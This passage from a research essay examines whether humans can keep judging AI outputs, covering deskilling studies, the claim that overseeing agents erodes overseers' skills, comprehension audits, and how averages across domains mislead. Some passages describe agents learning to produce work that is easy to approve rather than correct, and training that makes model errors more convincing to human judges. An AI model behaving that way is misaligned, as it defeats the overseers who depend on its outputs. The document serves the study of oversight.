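The set-up also raised scores more than the newer model did. Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 added 1.9 points, while putting GPT-5.4 into the clinicians' product added 10.9. Someone who compared GPT-5 alone with the new product would find a rise of 12.8 points and could mistakenly credit all of it to a better model.

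These scores can't be used to extend the HealthBench trend, because the new test uses different conversations and is deliberately difficult. About a third of it comes from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This probably lowers the models' scores more than the physicians', so M − H might be larger on a typical sample of clinical questions. On the other hand, OpenAI both built the test and entered its own models, which may have favored them.

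### Experiments that repeat one design

Very few experiments test human participants and several models with the same design. Three recent experiments come close, but each leaves out part of the crossed design.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work either without AI or with one of 13 models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. To compare people with models working alone, Merali used only tasks that could be done without outside tools, such as analysing data or writing a report.

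People averaged a grade of 3.52 on these tasks without AI and 4.34 with it, and the assisted grade was about the same whichever model they used. The models' own grades rose by 0.51 for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. People therefore improved on the work of the weakest models, which scored roughly 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but handed in worse work than the strongest models produced by themselves. The equivalent of the judgment gap, the model's grade minus the assisted grade, went from about −0.8 to more than 1.5 grade points.

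The assisted result is based on only 167 pieces of work, but they are enough to rule out a rise as steep as the models' own. The 95% interval for the change in assisted grades per tenfold increase in computing power is about −0.3 to 0.3. Merali also reports that grades rose significantly with the model's release date, by 0.03 points per month. That analysis appears to include the people without AI, recorded as if they had used a model from month zero, so some of the rise may be the difference between having AI and not having it.

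Grades may have stayed flat because people aimed for a standard they considered good enough. The bonus required a grade of 5, and nothing rewarded a 6 or 7. They may also have been unable to tell how good the model's draft was and rewritten the best parts. The participants were producing work rather than judging it, but they still had to judge how much of the draft to keep.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators, Merali found that the benefit of a more powerful model depended on how quickly the translators worked without AI. If that holds for other work, recruiting faster or slower people for a later test would change the apparent trend.

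*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains with stronger models. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, first answered multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam on their own. They then read an analysis by one of eight models and could change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

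| Assistant | Model alone (M) | Assistance gain (A − H) | Judgment gap (M − A), approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 8.0 points | 0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 12.0 points | 24 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 18.5 points | 21 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 18.8 points | 20 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0 points | 28 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 23.2 points | 18 points |

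The last column assumes that every group started from the overall average of 45.7%. The other two models were variants of Llama-3.1-8B and gave similar results. Each model had about 117 answers on average, so each gain could be off by roughly seven to ten points by chance, and the order of the top four is unreliable. The contrast between the weakest model and the strongest ones is more reliable. GPT-5.1 helped people almost three times as much as Llama-3.1-8B did, but its users were much further behind their assistant.

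The multiple-choice format may explain why assisted scores rose here but not in Merali's experiment. Someone who trusts the model can adopt its answer in full, while a report offers many chances to change something that was already good. Even so, participants changed only 37.8% of their answers after reading GPT-5.1's analysis.

The models in the table differ in size and developer as well as age, so the table doesn't show a sequence of generations. Also, no group of participants reconsidered their answers without AI. When a participant's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong, the participant still switched to the correct answer 17.4% of the time. Some of those changes may have come from useful information in the model's flawed analysis, and others from thinking again.

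Merali and Cheng varied the assistant and kept the tasks the same, while Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, varied the material that people judged. Participants read a short story about an event such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and then two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a model. Some had to pick the model's answer and others the person's. About 1,900 people judged GPT-4's answers, and a similar number judged GPT-5's. Each model also judged its own generation's answers.

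| Sensitivity (d′) | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, picking the model's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People, picking the person's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same model, picking the model's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same model, picking the person's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

A d′ of 0 means guessing. The negative value means GPT-4 usually mistook its own answers for the human ones. People were better judges than GPT-4 but far worse ones than GPT-5.

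GPT-5's answers still contained plenty of clues to their source. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typos identified the source 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, and human judges relied on that. Most of the difference in length disappeared with GPT-5, and the judges made little use of the remaining clues, such as denser punctuation and fewer typos. Nobody in the experiment had an AI assistant, but one that pointed out these clues might have helped.

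This is the clearest evidence that a newer model's output can be harder for people to judge under the same procedure, although the task was to judge who wrote an answer, not whether it was correct. It is more likely that GPT-5 is the better judge than that it had easier material, since both people and the statistical model did worse on GPT-5's answers. Easier material remains possible in principle because GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not judge each other's answers.

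### What two dates can establish

Two measurements can show whether a particular change of model made assisted people more or less accurate, if the items, raters, interface and scoring stay the same. They can also refute a general claim. For example, if physicians truly couldn't improve the April 2025 answers in HealthBench, then experts can't always improve a model's work.

Measurements at two dates can't show whether a change is steady or how fast it will continue. On HealthBench Professional, for example, the base-model score fell by 0.3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, then rose by 2.2 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Someone who compared only one of these pairs would report either no progress or fairly quick progress.

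Changes in the judgment gap are also hard to measure precisely because they depend on four accuracy scores, one for the model and one for the assisted people at each of two dates. If each score were about 75% and came from 200 independent judgments, the change in the gap would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Using the same items for all four scores would reduce that margin, since a hard item lowers several of the scores together.

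Researchers testing a new assistant can check for changes unrelated to the model by repeating part of the earlier test with the old assistant. Suppose people using the old assistant judged 80% of the old outputs correctly in the first test, and a new group scores 83% under the same conditions. The three extra points must come from the raters, the scoring or chance, since the model is the same, and the researchers should allow for them before attributing any improvement to the new assistant.

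## What people can judge once the assistant is removed

Assisted accuracy (A) measures what people can do with the assistant, but working with it may also change H, their accuracy without it. Someone who lets the AI find every bug gets no practice, while someone who studies the AI's corrections may learn from them. Even if these two people have the same assisted accuracy today, their unaided accuracy could be very different in a year.

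Retained skill is what people can still judge alone after working with AI. To measure an assistant's effect on it, an experimenter first tests everyone without AI. A random half then works with the assistant for some weeks or months, while the other half does the same work without it. Everyone then takes a second test without AI, with new items of equal difficulty.

effect on retained skill = change in H with assistance − change in H without assistance.

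The comparison group matters because people also improve through ordinary practice. If H rises from 70% to 71% in the assisted group and from 70% to 77% in the comparison group, neither group has lost skill, but the assisted group has missed out on six points of learning. Testing only the assisted group would show a slight improvement and miss that shortfall.

A fall in H also makes the assistant look more helpful. If H drops from 70% to 60% while A stays at 80%, the assistance gain doubles from 10 points to 20, although assisted people judge no better than before. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, therefore separates AI's "tool" effect, which lasts only while the AI is available, from a possible "trainer" effect, which users keep when they work alone.

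### Learning a new skill with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. They used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request, and the other had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

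The AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%, so the AI group's score was 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", which is the difference in percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be due to chance. The largest difference in scores was on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to notice that AI-written code is wrong.

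The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
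| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use an assistant without learning less, but participants chose how to work, and the stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

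The main result doesn't have this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to use the AI or work without it. But it is imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. And since nobody knew Trio beforehand, the experiment measured how much people failed to learn rather than how much existing knowledge they lost.

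*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a related experiment by Sankaranarayanan. People with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was more structured. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the structured group. The result shows that the form of assistance matters, but because both groups had used AI, it doesn't show how either would compare with people who never had it.

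### Keeping an old skill

The best evidence on existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

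In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in the 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3% in 734 examinations.

The AI therefore seems to help by about 3 points compared with unaided work in the same months, but to hurt by about 3 points compared with unaided work before it arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have overstated the benefit of such systems because the doctors in the unaided arm were already used to AI.

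The adenoma detection rate can't show how accurate the doctors were, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. The rate would also fall if adenomas were less common among the later patients. Those patients were somewhat younger, which lowers the rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex.

However, no group of doctors worked without AI throughout, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from other changes that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, as they would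 if those high rates had been partly luck, though this doesn't explain why rates fell at all four centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in its literature search. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. In the trial, 13 doctors aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

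| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of about two.

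The less experienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears after statistical adjustment. One likely reason is that three doctors with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. This trial had no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months between the first and last phases, and they might have improved more in that time without AI.

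Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have been looking less carefully because they were used to having help, and would recover after a while without it. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI much, since they did no better with it than without it.

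### Evidence of improvement

Some people seem to get better at unaided work after they start using AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study in which Okumura and colleagues tracked colonoscopies done without AI by doctors who had begun using it for other colonoscopies. Detection didn't decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas learned faster, while those who found few showed no significant change. But ordinary experience over three years could account for much of this.

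Supervised programming contests can also help reveal retained skill, since two programmers can submit equally good work with AI even when one has learned much less. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI use, from 2018 to 2025. He linked them to the entrants of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao interprets his results as a sign that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to add to their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. The evidence is observational, so more committed programmers may both practise more and use AI differently.

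Experiments on learning are less encouraging on the whole. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI repeatedly improves performance on the task at hand, but later performance without it stays flat or falls, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

Even if people's unaided skill improves, they may not catch up with the AI. A Go player can get better by studying with a program and still lose every game against it.

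### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents damages the very abilities that oversight requires. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can do costly or irreversible things that neither advance testing nor a check of the finished output will reliably catch, so people have to supervise them as they work.
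2. Supervision takes attention, an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing, critical judgment and knowledge of the task.
3. Extended use of automation weakens these abilities, because people get less practice and stop paying close attention.
4. Overseeing an agent, as companies currently design the job, is extended use of automation. The overseer mostly approves requests, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it.
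5. Overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them.
6. If developers then train agents on these people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of work that is correct.

The third step draws on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

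The experiments give the third step partial support. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that people who lean on AI acquire less of a new skill, at least in the short run. For existing skills, the Polish study points to a loss, and the Norwegian trial suggests that any loss may be temporary. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people writing essays with AI, which showed reduced connectivity. But doing less mental work with help doesn't necessarily mean losing the ability to do it alone.

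The fourth step has the least evidence. Shen and Tamkin's participants had an assistant in a sidebar, and the doctors did the examinations themselves while the AI marked spots on a screen. An agent takes over much more of the work, so the loss could well be larger, but none of these experiments tested people before and after a period of overseeing agents. On the sixth step, Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's errors more convincing to people. Their judges were short of time, but they had not been worn down by months of approving requests.

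Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The Norwegian trial slightly supports the objection, but only for a much simpler tool.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. The Polish centres unintentionally did something close to this, since the AI was off for 47% of the examinations after its introduction. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which would reveal when overseers had stopped catching them but wouldn't preserve their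 skill.

### Testing understanding without AI

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a proposal by Lin and colleagues for a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a minimum level of understanding below which human oversight becomes a formality. Institutions would periodically test people without AI and take corrective action if they fell below it.

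It is hard to tell how much overseers must understand to catch flawed outputs. One could give them a comprehension test and a set of outputs, some with planted errors, then look for the test score below which they flag flawed outputs no more often than sound ones. There may be no such score, and if the share of flawed outputs they catch declines gradually with understanding, someone has to decide how much decline is acceptable.

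Bodkin and colleagues turn the general idea into a procedure for companies that use AI to develop AI, prompted partly by signs that human review of code is thinning out in open-source AI projects. Their comprehension audit works like this:

1. Independent auditors with expert knowledge spend months inside the company, learning its systems and following its work.
2. They select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, either at random or because there are signs that nobody looked at it closely.
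3. They study it and prepare questions. The people responsible learn of the audit only when the auditors schedule a meeting, with too little notice to cram.
4. At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
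5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the company can appeal. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the contributors fix the problem. Repeated failures can cost the whole unit its permission to release anything.

The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers |
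|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, the process and reasons behind decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier exists because nobody fully understands why modern AI models behave as they do, and contributors only have to match what is generally known in the field. For each important aspect, at least one contributor must be able to answer questions about it, but no one person has to understand everything.

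The audits cover only a sample of the work. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if f is 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Measuring how common failures are is much harder than finding one. If four of 17 audits ended in failure, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 50%, so a company would need many more audits to tell whether understanding was declining from one year to the next.

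Nobody has much experience with these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading criteria are immature. The audits also test whether people can explain a system, but a contributor could describe the design perfectly and still miss a faulty line of code. Auditors could test whether contributors notice errors by planting one in a copy of the contribution and asking them to find it.

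### If the assistant is always there

One might reply that none of this matters as long as people keep their assistants. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and it does them no harm because they have calculators. If the assistant is always available, A determines how good people's decisions are, whatever happens to H. This seems right for work that is easy to check and that the assistant does reliably. The reply also gets stronger as assistants improve, because they leave fewer errors for people to find alone.

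The exception is an assistant that isn't always available, since it may go down, its developer may withdraw it, or an employer may switch it off. If AI did reduce detection in the Polish centres, most of the harm fell on patients examined on days without it.

Unaided skill also matters when the assistant is running but misses something. The formula for the assisted hit rate, m × a + (1 − m) × h, represents this skill as h, the share of the AI's missed errors that the person finds. With m at 71% and a at 80%, a fall in h from 20% to 5% lowers the overall hit rate only from 63% to 58%, even though people find a quarter as many of the errors that only they could have caught. They may also become worse at telling the assistant's correct warnings from its false alarms.

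An assistant is least useful as a substitute for skill when people are judging the assistant itself. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. If both copies make the same mistake, probably only someone who can still read the code will notice.

The reply also assumes there will still be experts to write answer keys, audit work and train newcomers. Today's experts mostly learned their jobs without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that company and research data on AI adoption show much more about how people use the skills they already have than about whether the next generation is acquiring them. Assisted accuracy at a company could hold steady for years while fewer and fewer of its newer staff could do the work alone, and managers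 might not find out until the experienced staff had retired.

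## Why one number can mislead when ability differs by domain

A company that wants to notice such a decline has to test its staff on several kinds of work. Suppose its reviewers check AI-written customer emails, spreadsheets and security code. The company could report a judgment gap for each kind of work or a single average. Managers will probably prefer the average, because they have one decision to make, such as whether to adopt a new model.

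### The case for one figure

A single number works well if a model that is better at one task is usually better at others, which is largely true of AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared model rankings across about 15 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

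Researchers can also find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), this sum accounted for 79.4% of the variation. A similar method in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave 75% across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the figure was about half.

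A pooled figure is also less affected by chance. If people and the model each score about 75% on 600 independent judgments, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 5 points. Splitting the same data evenly into three domains gives three gaps, each with a margin of about 8.5 points. Pooling doesn't remove every source of noise, though. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography* that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise of unknown size.

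The correlations may also be weaker among current models than in these figures. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlation between tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked at four benchmarks over shorter periods. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release models that reason at length before answering. This is weak evidence of a change, because with only four models the main component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

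A bigger problem is that these correlations describe models, not people. Suppose models improve from 60% to 80% accuracy in two domains, while assisted people stay at 90% in the first and 50% in the second. The models' scores are perfectly correlated, but the judgment gap (model accuracy minus assisted people's accuracy) goes from −30 to −10 points in the first domain and from 10 to 30 in the second. The models overtake people in neither domain, since they are still behind in the first and were already ahead in the second. Yet the average gap goes from −10 to 10 points, which wrongly suggests that the models overtook people.

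The average does reflect the change accurately here, because the gap moved by 20 points in both domains. That depends on people's assisted accuracy staying the same in every domain. If a new assistant helps people a lot with spreadsheets but hardly at all with code, the gaps will change by different amounts even if the model improves equally at both.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the best-known single measure of AI models' overall ability. Epoch AI says it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is much like item response theory but uses whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

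The index is useful for tracking models over several years. It can link a benchmark that has become too easy to a newer one, using models tested on both. A researcher could use it to check whether the models in an oversight study were typical of their time, or to estimate how much more capable a later model was.

A single score based on AI benchmarks can't show whether overseers are keeping up, because it doesn't measure people's accuracy with or without AI. Two companies could use the same model and have very different judgment gaps because one trains its reviewers better. Benchmark scores also measure how often a model is right, not how easily people notice its mistakes. And the difficulty estimates come from models' results, so they reflect what is hard for models, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out.

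The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human scores to add people to the index as extra test takers, and cautioned that models do not exceed experts on every kind of ability. The index can't represent such a mixed result, because it predicts that a test taker with a higher C will do better on every benchmark. If people beat a model on visual puzzles but lose to it on chemistry questions, no two values of C will fit both results.

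Models also differ in ways that a single value of C can't capture. Anthropic's Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general scores predict, and worse on maths, although the maths shortfall is small for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An overseer who checks maths might therefore find more mistakes from one model than from another with the same general score.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for maths, software and cybersecurity. These scores can show that a model is relatively strong in one domain, but not whether models in general are improving faster in maths than in software, because the method scales the scores in every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. To find out in which domain the judgment gap is growing fastest, a researcher would have to use the original test results.

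How long one number will remain a good summary depends on why scores on different abilities rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers do separate work to improve each ability, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If it is right, scores will stop moving together when developers concentrate on some abilities and neglect others.

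### How the weights can reverse a trend

Every average across domains uses weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately:

average gap = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + w₃ × gap₃,

where the weights add up to 1. Here are invented gaps for the company's three kinds of work.

| Judgment gap in points | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Spreadsheets | 10 | 2 | −8 |
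| Security code | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Average with equal weights | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 3 | 6.4 | +3.4 |

With equal weights the gap has narrowed slightly, but with more weight on security code it has more than doubled. Both averages are correct.

The second set of weights could come from the company's actual work. Suppose its staff review 600 emails, 300 spreadsheets and 100 pieces of security code a month. Suppose also that, compared with a mistake in an email, a mistake in a spreadsheet does twice as much harm and one in security code does 18 times as much. Multiplying reviews by harm gives 600, 600 and 1,800, or weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the company weighted by the number of reviews alone, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average gap would fall from 6 points to 1.6.

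So whether the average gap widens or narrows depends on how harmful the company thinks a mistake in security code is compared with one in an email. With these numbers of reviews, the gap stays the same if the security mistake is 7.8 times as harmful, widens if the ratio is higher, and narrows if it is lower. Few companies could estimate that ratio precisely.

However, if the gap moves in the same direction in every domain, the average moves in that direction for any positive weights, because a weighted sum of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. The weights then affect only the size of the change, so it is worth checking whether the gap narrows in some domains and widens in others before arguing about weights.

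The exception holds only if the weights are the same on both dates. Suppose the gap falls from 2 points to 1 on easy work and from 12 to 10 on hard work. If people give the better model harder tasks and the share of hard work grows from 20% to 50%, the average gap rises from 4 points to 5.5, even though the gap fell on both kinds of work.

Even with equal weights, the average depends on how someone has divided the work into domains. If the company counted web security and network security as separate domains, each with the same gaps as security code in the table, the equally weighted average would rise from 3.75 to 5.5 instead of falling from 5 to 4, with no change in the reviewers or the models.

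Pooling all the items in a test also gives more weight to domains with more items. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested models on 413 questions about European business decisions. Product questions made up 34% of the set and finance questions 18%, so an overall score gives product questions almost twice the weight, though nothing suggests that product decisions matter twice as much to executives.

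### Help that raises and lowers performance

Assistance can even improve performance on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally difficult. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple instructions.

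The other half worked on a business case, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. In each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

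| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Business case: grade for coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 improved consultants' work on the shoe tasks but made them less likely to solve the business case. The training slightly increased the benefit on the shoe tasks and may also have increased the harm on the business case, though the latter is statistically less certain.

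The people who graded coherence didn't know the correct answer to the case. They rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent than those of consultants without AI, including when the recommendations were wrong. A manager could therefore have found an AI user's mistake more convincing than a similar one made without AI.

Averaging the two effects of GPT-4 requires a common unit, since one is a grade and the other a percentage. In standard deviations, GPT-4 without training raised performance by about 2.4 on the shoe tasks and lowered it by about 0.3 on the case. The average would look favourable unless the case had at least about 88% of the weight. But each consultant's shoe grade is an average over many tasks and graders, which reduces the differences between consultants and makes the gain look larger in standard deviations. The choice of unit therefore affects the average, just as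 the choice of weights does.

The experiment doesn't show how common harmful assistance is, because it included only one task of that kind, which the researchers designed to be difficult for GPT-4. It also included no answers from GPT-4 alone, so the judgment gap can't be calculated from it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might solve the case easily. The more lasting finding is that the consultants didn't recognise where GPT-4's competence ended, even on familiar work. A table with a single row for "consulting" wouldn't have shown them that limit either, because the row would have combined tasks within GPT-4's competence and tasks beyond it.

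### Gaps that narrowed at different speeds

Luo and Gao (2026) of Meta followed several gaps over time in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*. They studied AI agents that answer customers' questions for businesses. Human reviewers and an AI judge separately labelled the same conversations, marking, for example, whether the agent failed because of its own limitations or because the business never supplied the necessary information. Auditors then checked the labels.

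Luo and Gao scored both the human reviewers and the AI judge by net detection rate, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A score of 1 means perfect labels, and 0 means the labels carry no information. The human reviewers were ahead throughout the first four and a half months, so a narrowing gap here means the AI judge was catching up with them.

| What the label records | Human lead at the start | Human lead at the end | Judge's improvement |
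|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed because of its own limitations | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Conversation failed | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Business hadn't supplied the information | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Agent fully resolved the request | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The human lead shrank on all four labels, so an average with any positive weights would show the judge catching up. With equal weights, the lead fell by almost half, from 0.38 to 0.21. But it fell by about four-fifths on the agent's limitations and only a sixth on missing information. A manager deciding which labels to leave to the judge would need the figure for each label, because the average is far from both of these.

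A separate set of audits gave different results. At the last audit, the judge scored 0.686 on missing information, compared with 0.553 for the human comparison group, but only 0.550 on the agent's limitations, compared with 0.611. The judge would be slightly ahead overall if the two were weighted equally, but the human group would be ahead if the agent's limitations had more than about 69% of the weight. These audits used batches of conversations, while the table comes from overlapping two-week periods for one agent in one region. Luo and Gao conclude that which side is ahead depends on the kind of label and can change between samples and over time. They report no confidence intervals, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

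Over the next ten weeks, the scores were mostly flat, and the judge lost about two-fifths of its gain on missing information. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors' reference. Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown in the measurement, not as evidence of perfect reviewing. The company was also revising its guidelines, retraining reviewers and updating the judge throughout, so the study can't show what caused the earlier improvement.

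### Differences within a domain

Dividing results by subject may still not be enough. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the AI was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on the sentences where it was least confident. Difficulty can also change how models rank against each other. On EuroExec, Anthropic's Fable 5 came first overall, solving 56.9% of the questions, but second on the hardest ones. A company that used AI only for its hardest decisions might choose the wrong model if it went by the overall score.

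The type of error matters as well. For one of the agents in Luo and Gao's study, the judge and the human reviewers were both 75.0% accurate at deciding whether the agent had completed the customer's task, so the gap in accuracy was zero. But the judge recognised 68.6% of the completed tasks and the reviewers only 51.4%. Since both made the same number of mistakes, the judge must have approved more unfinished tasks. If wrongly approving a task does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, the human reviewers were the safer overseers. Combining the judge's labels with human review raised accuracy to 81.7%, as one would expect if the two made different mistakes.

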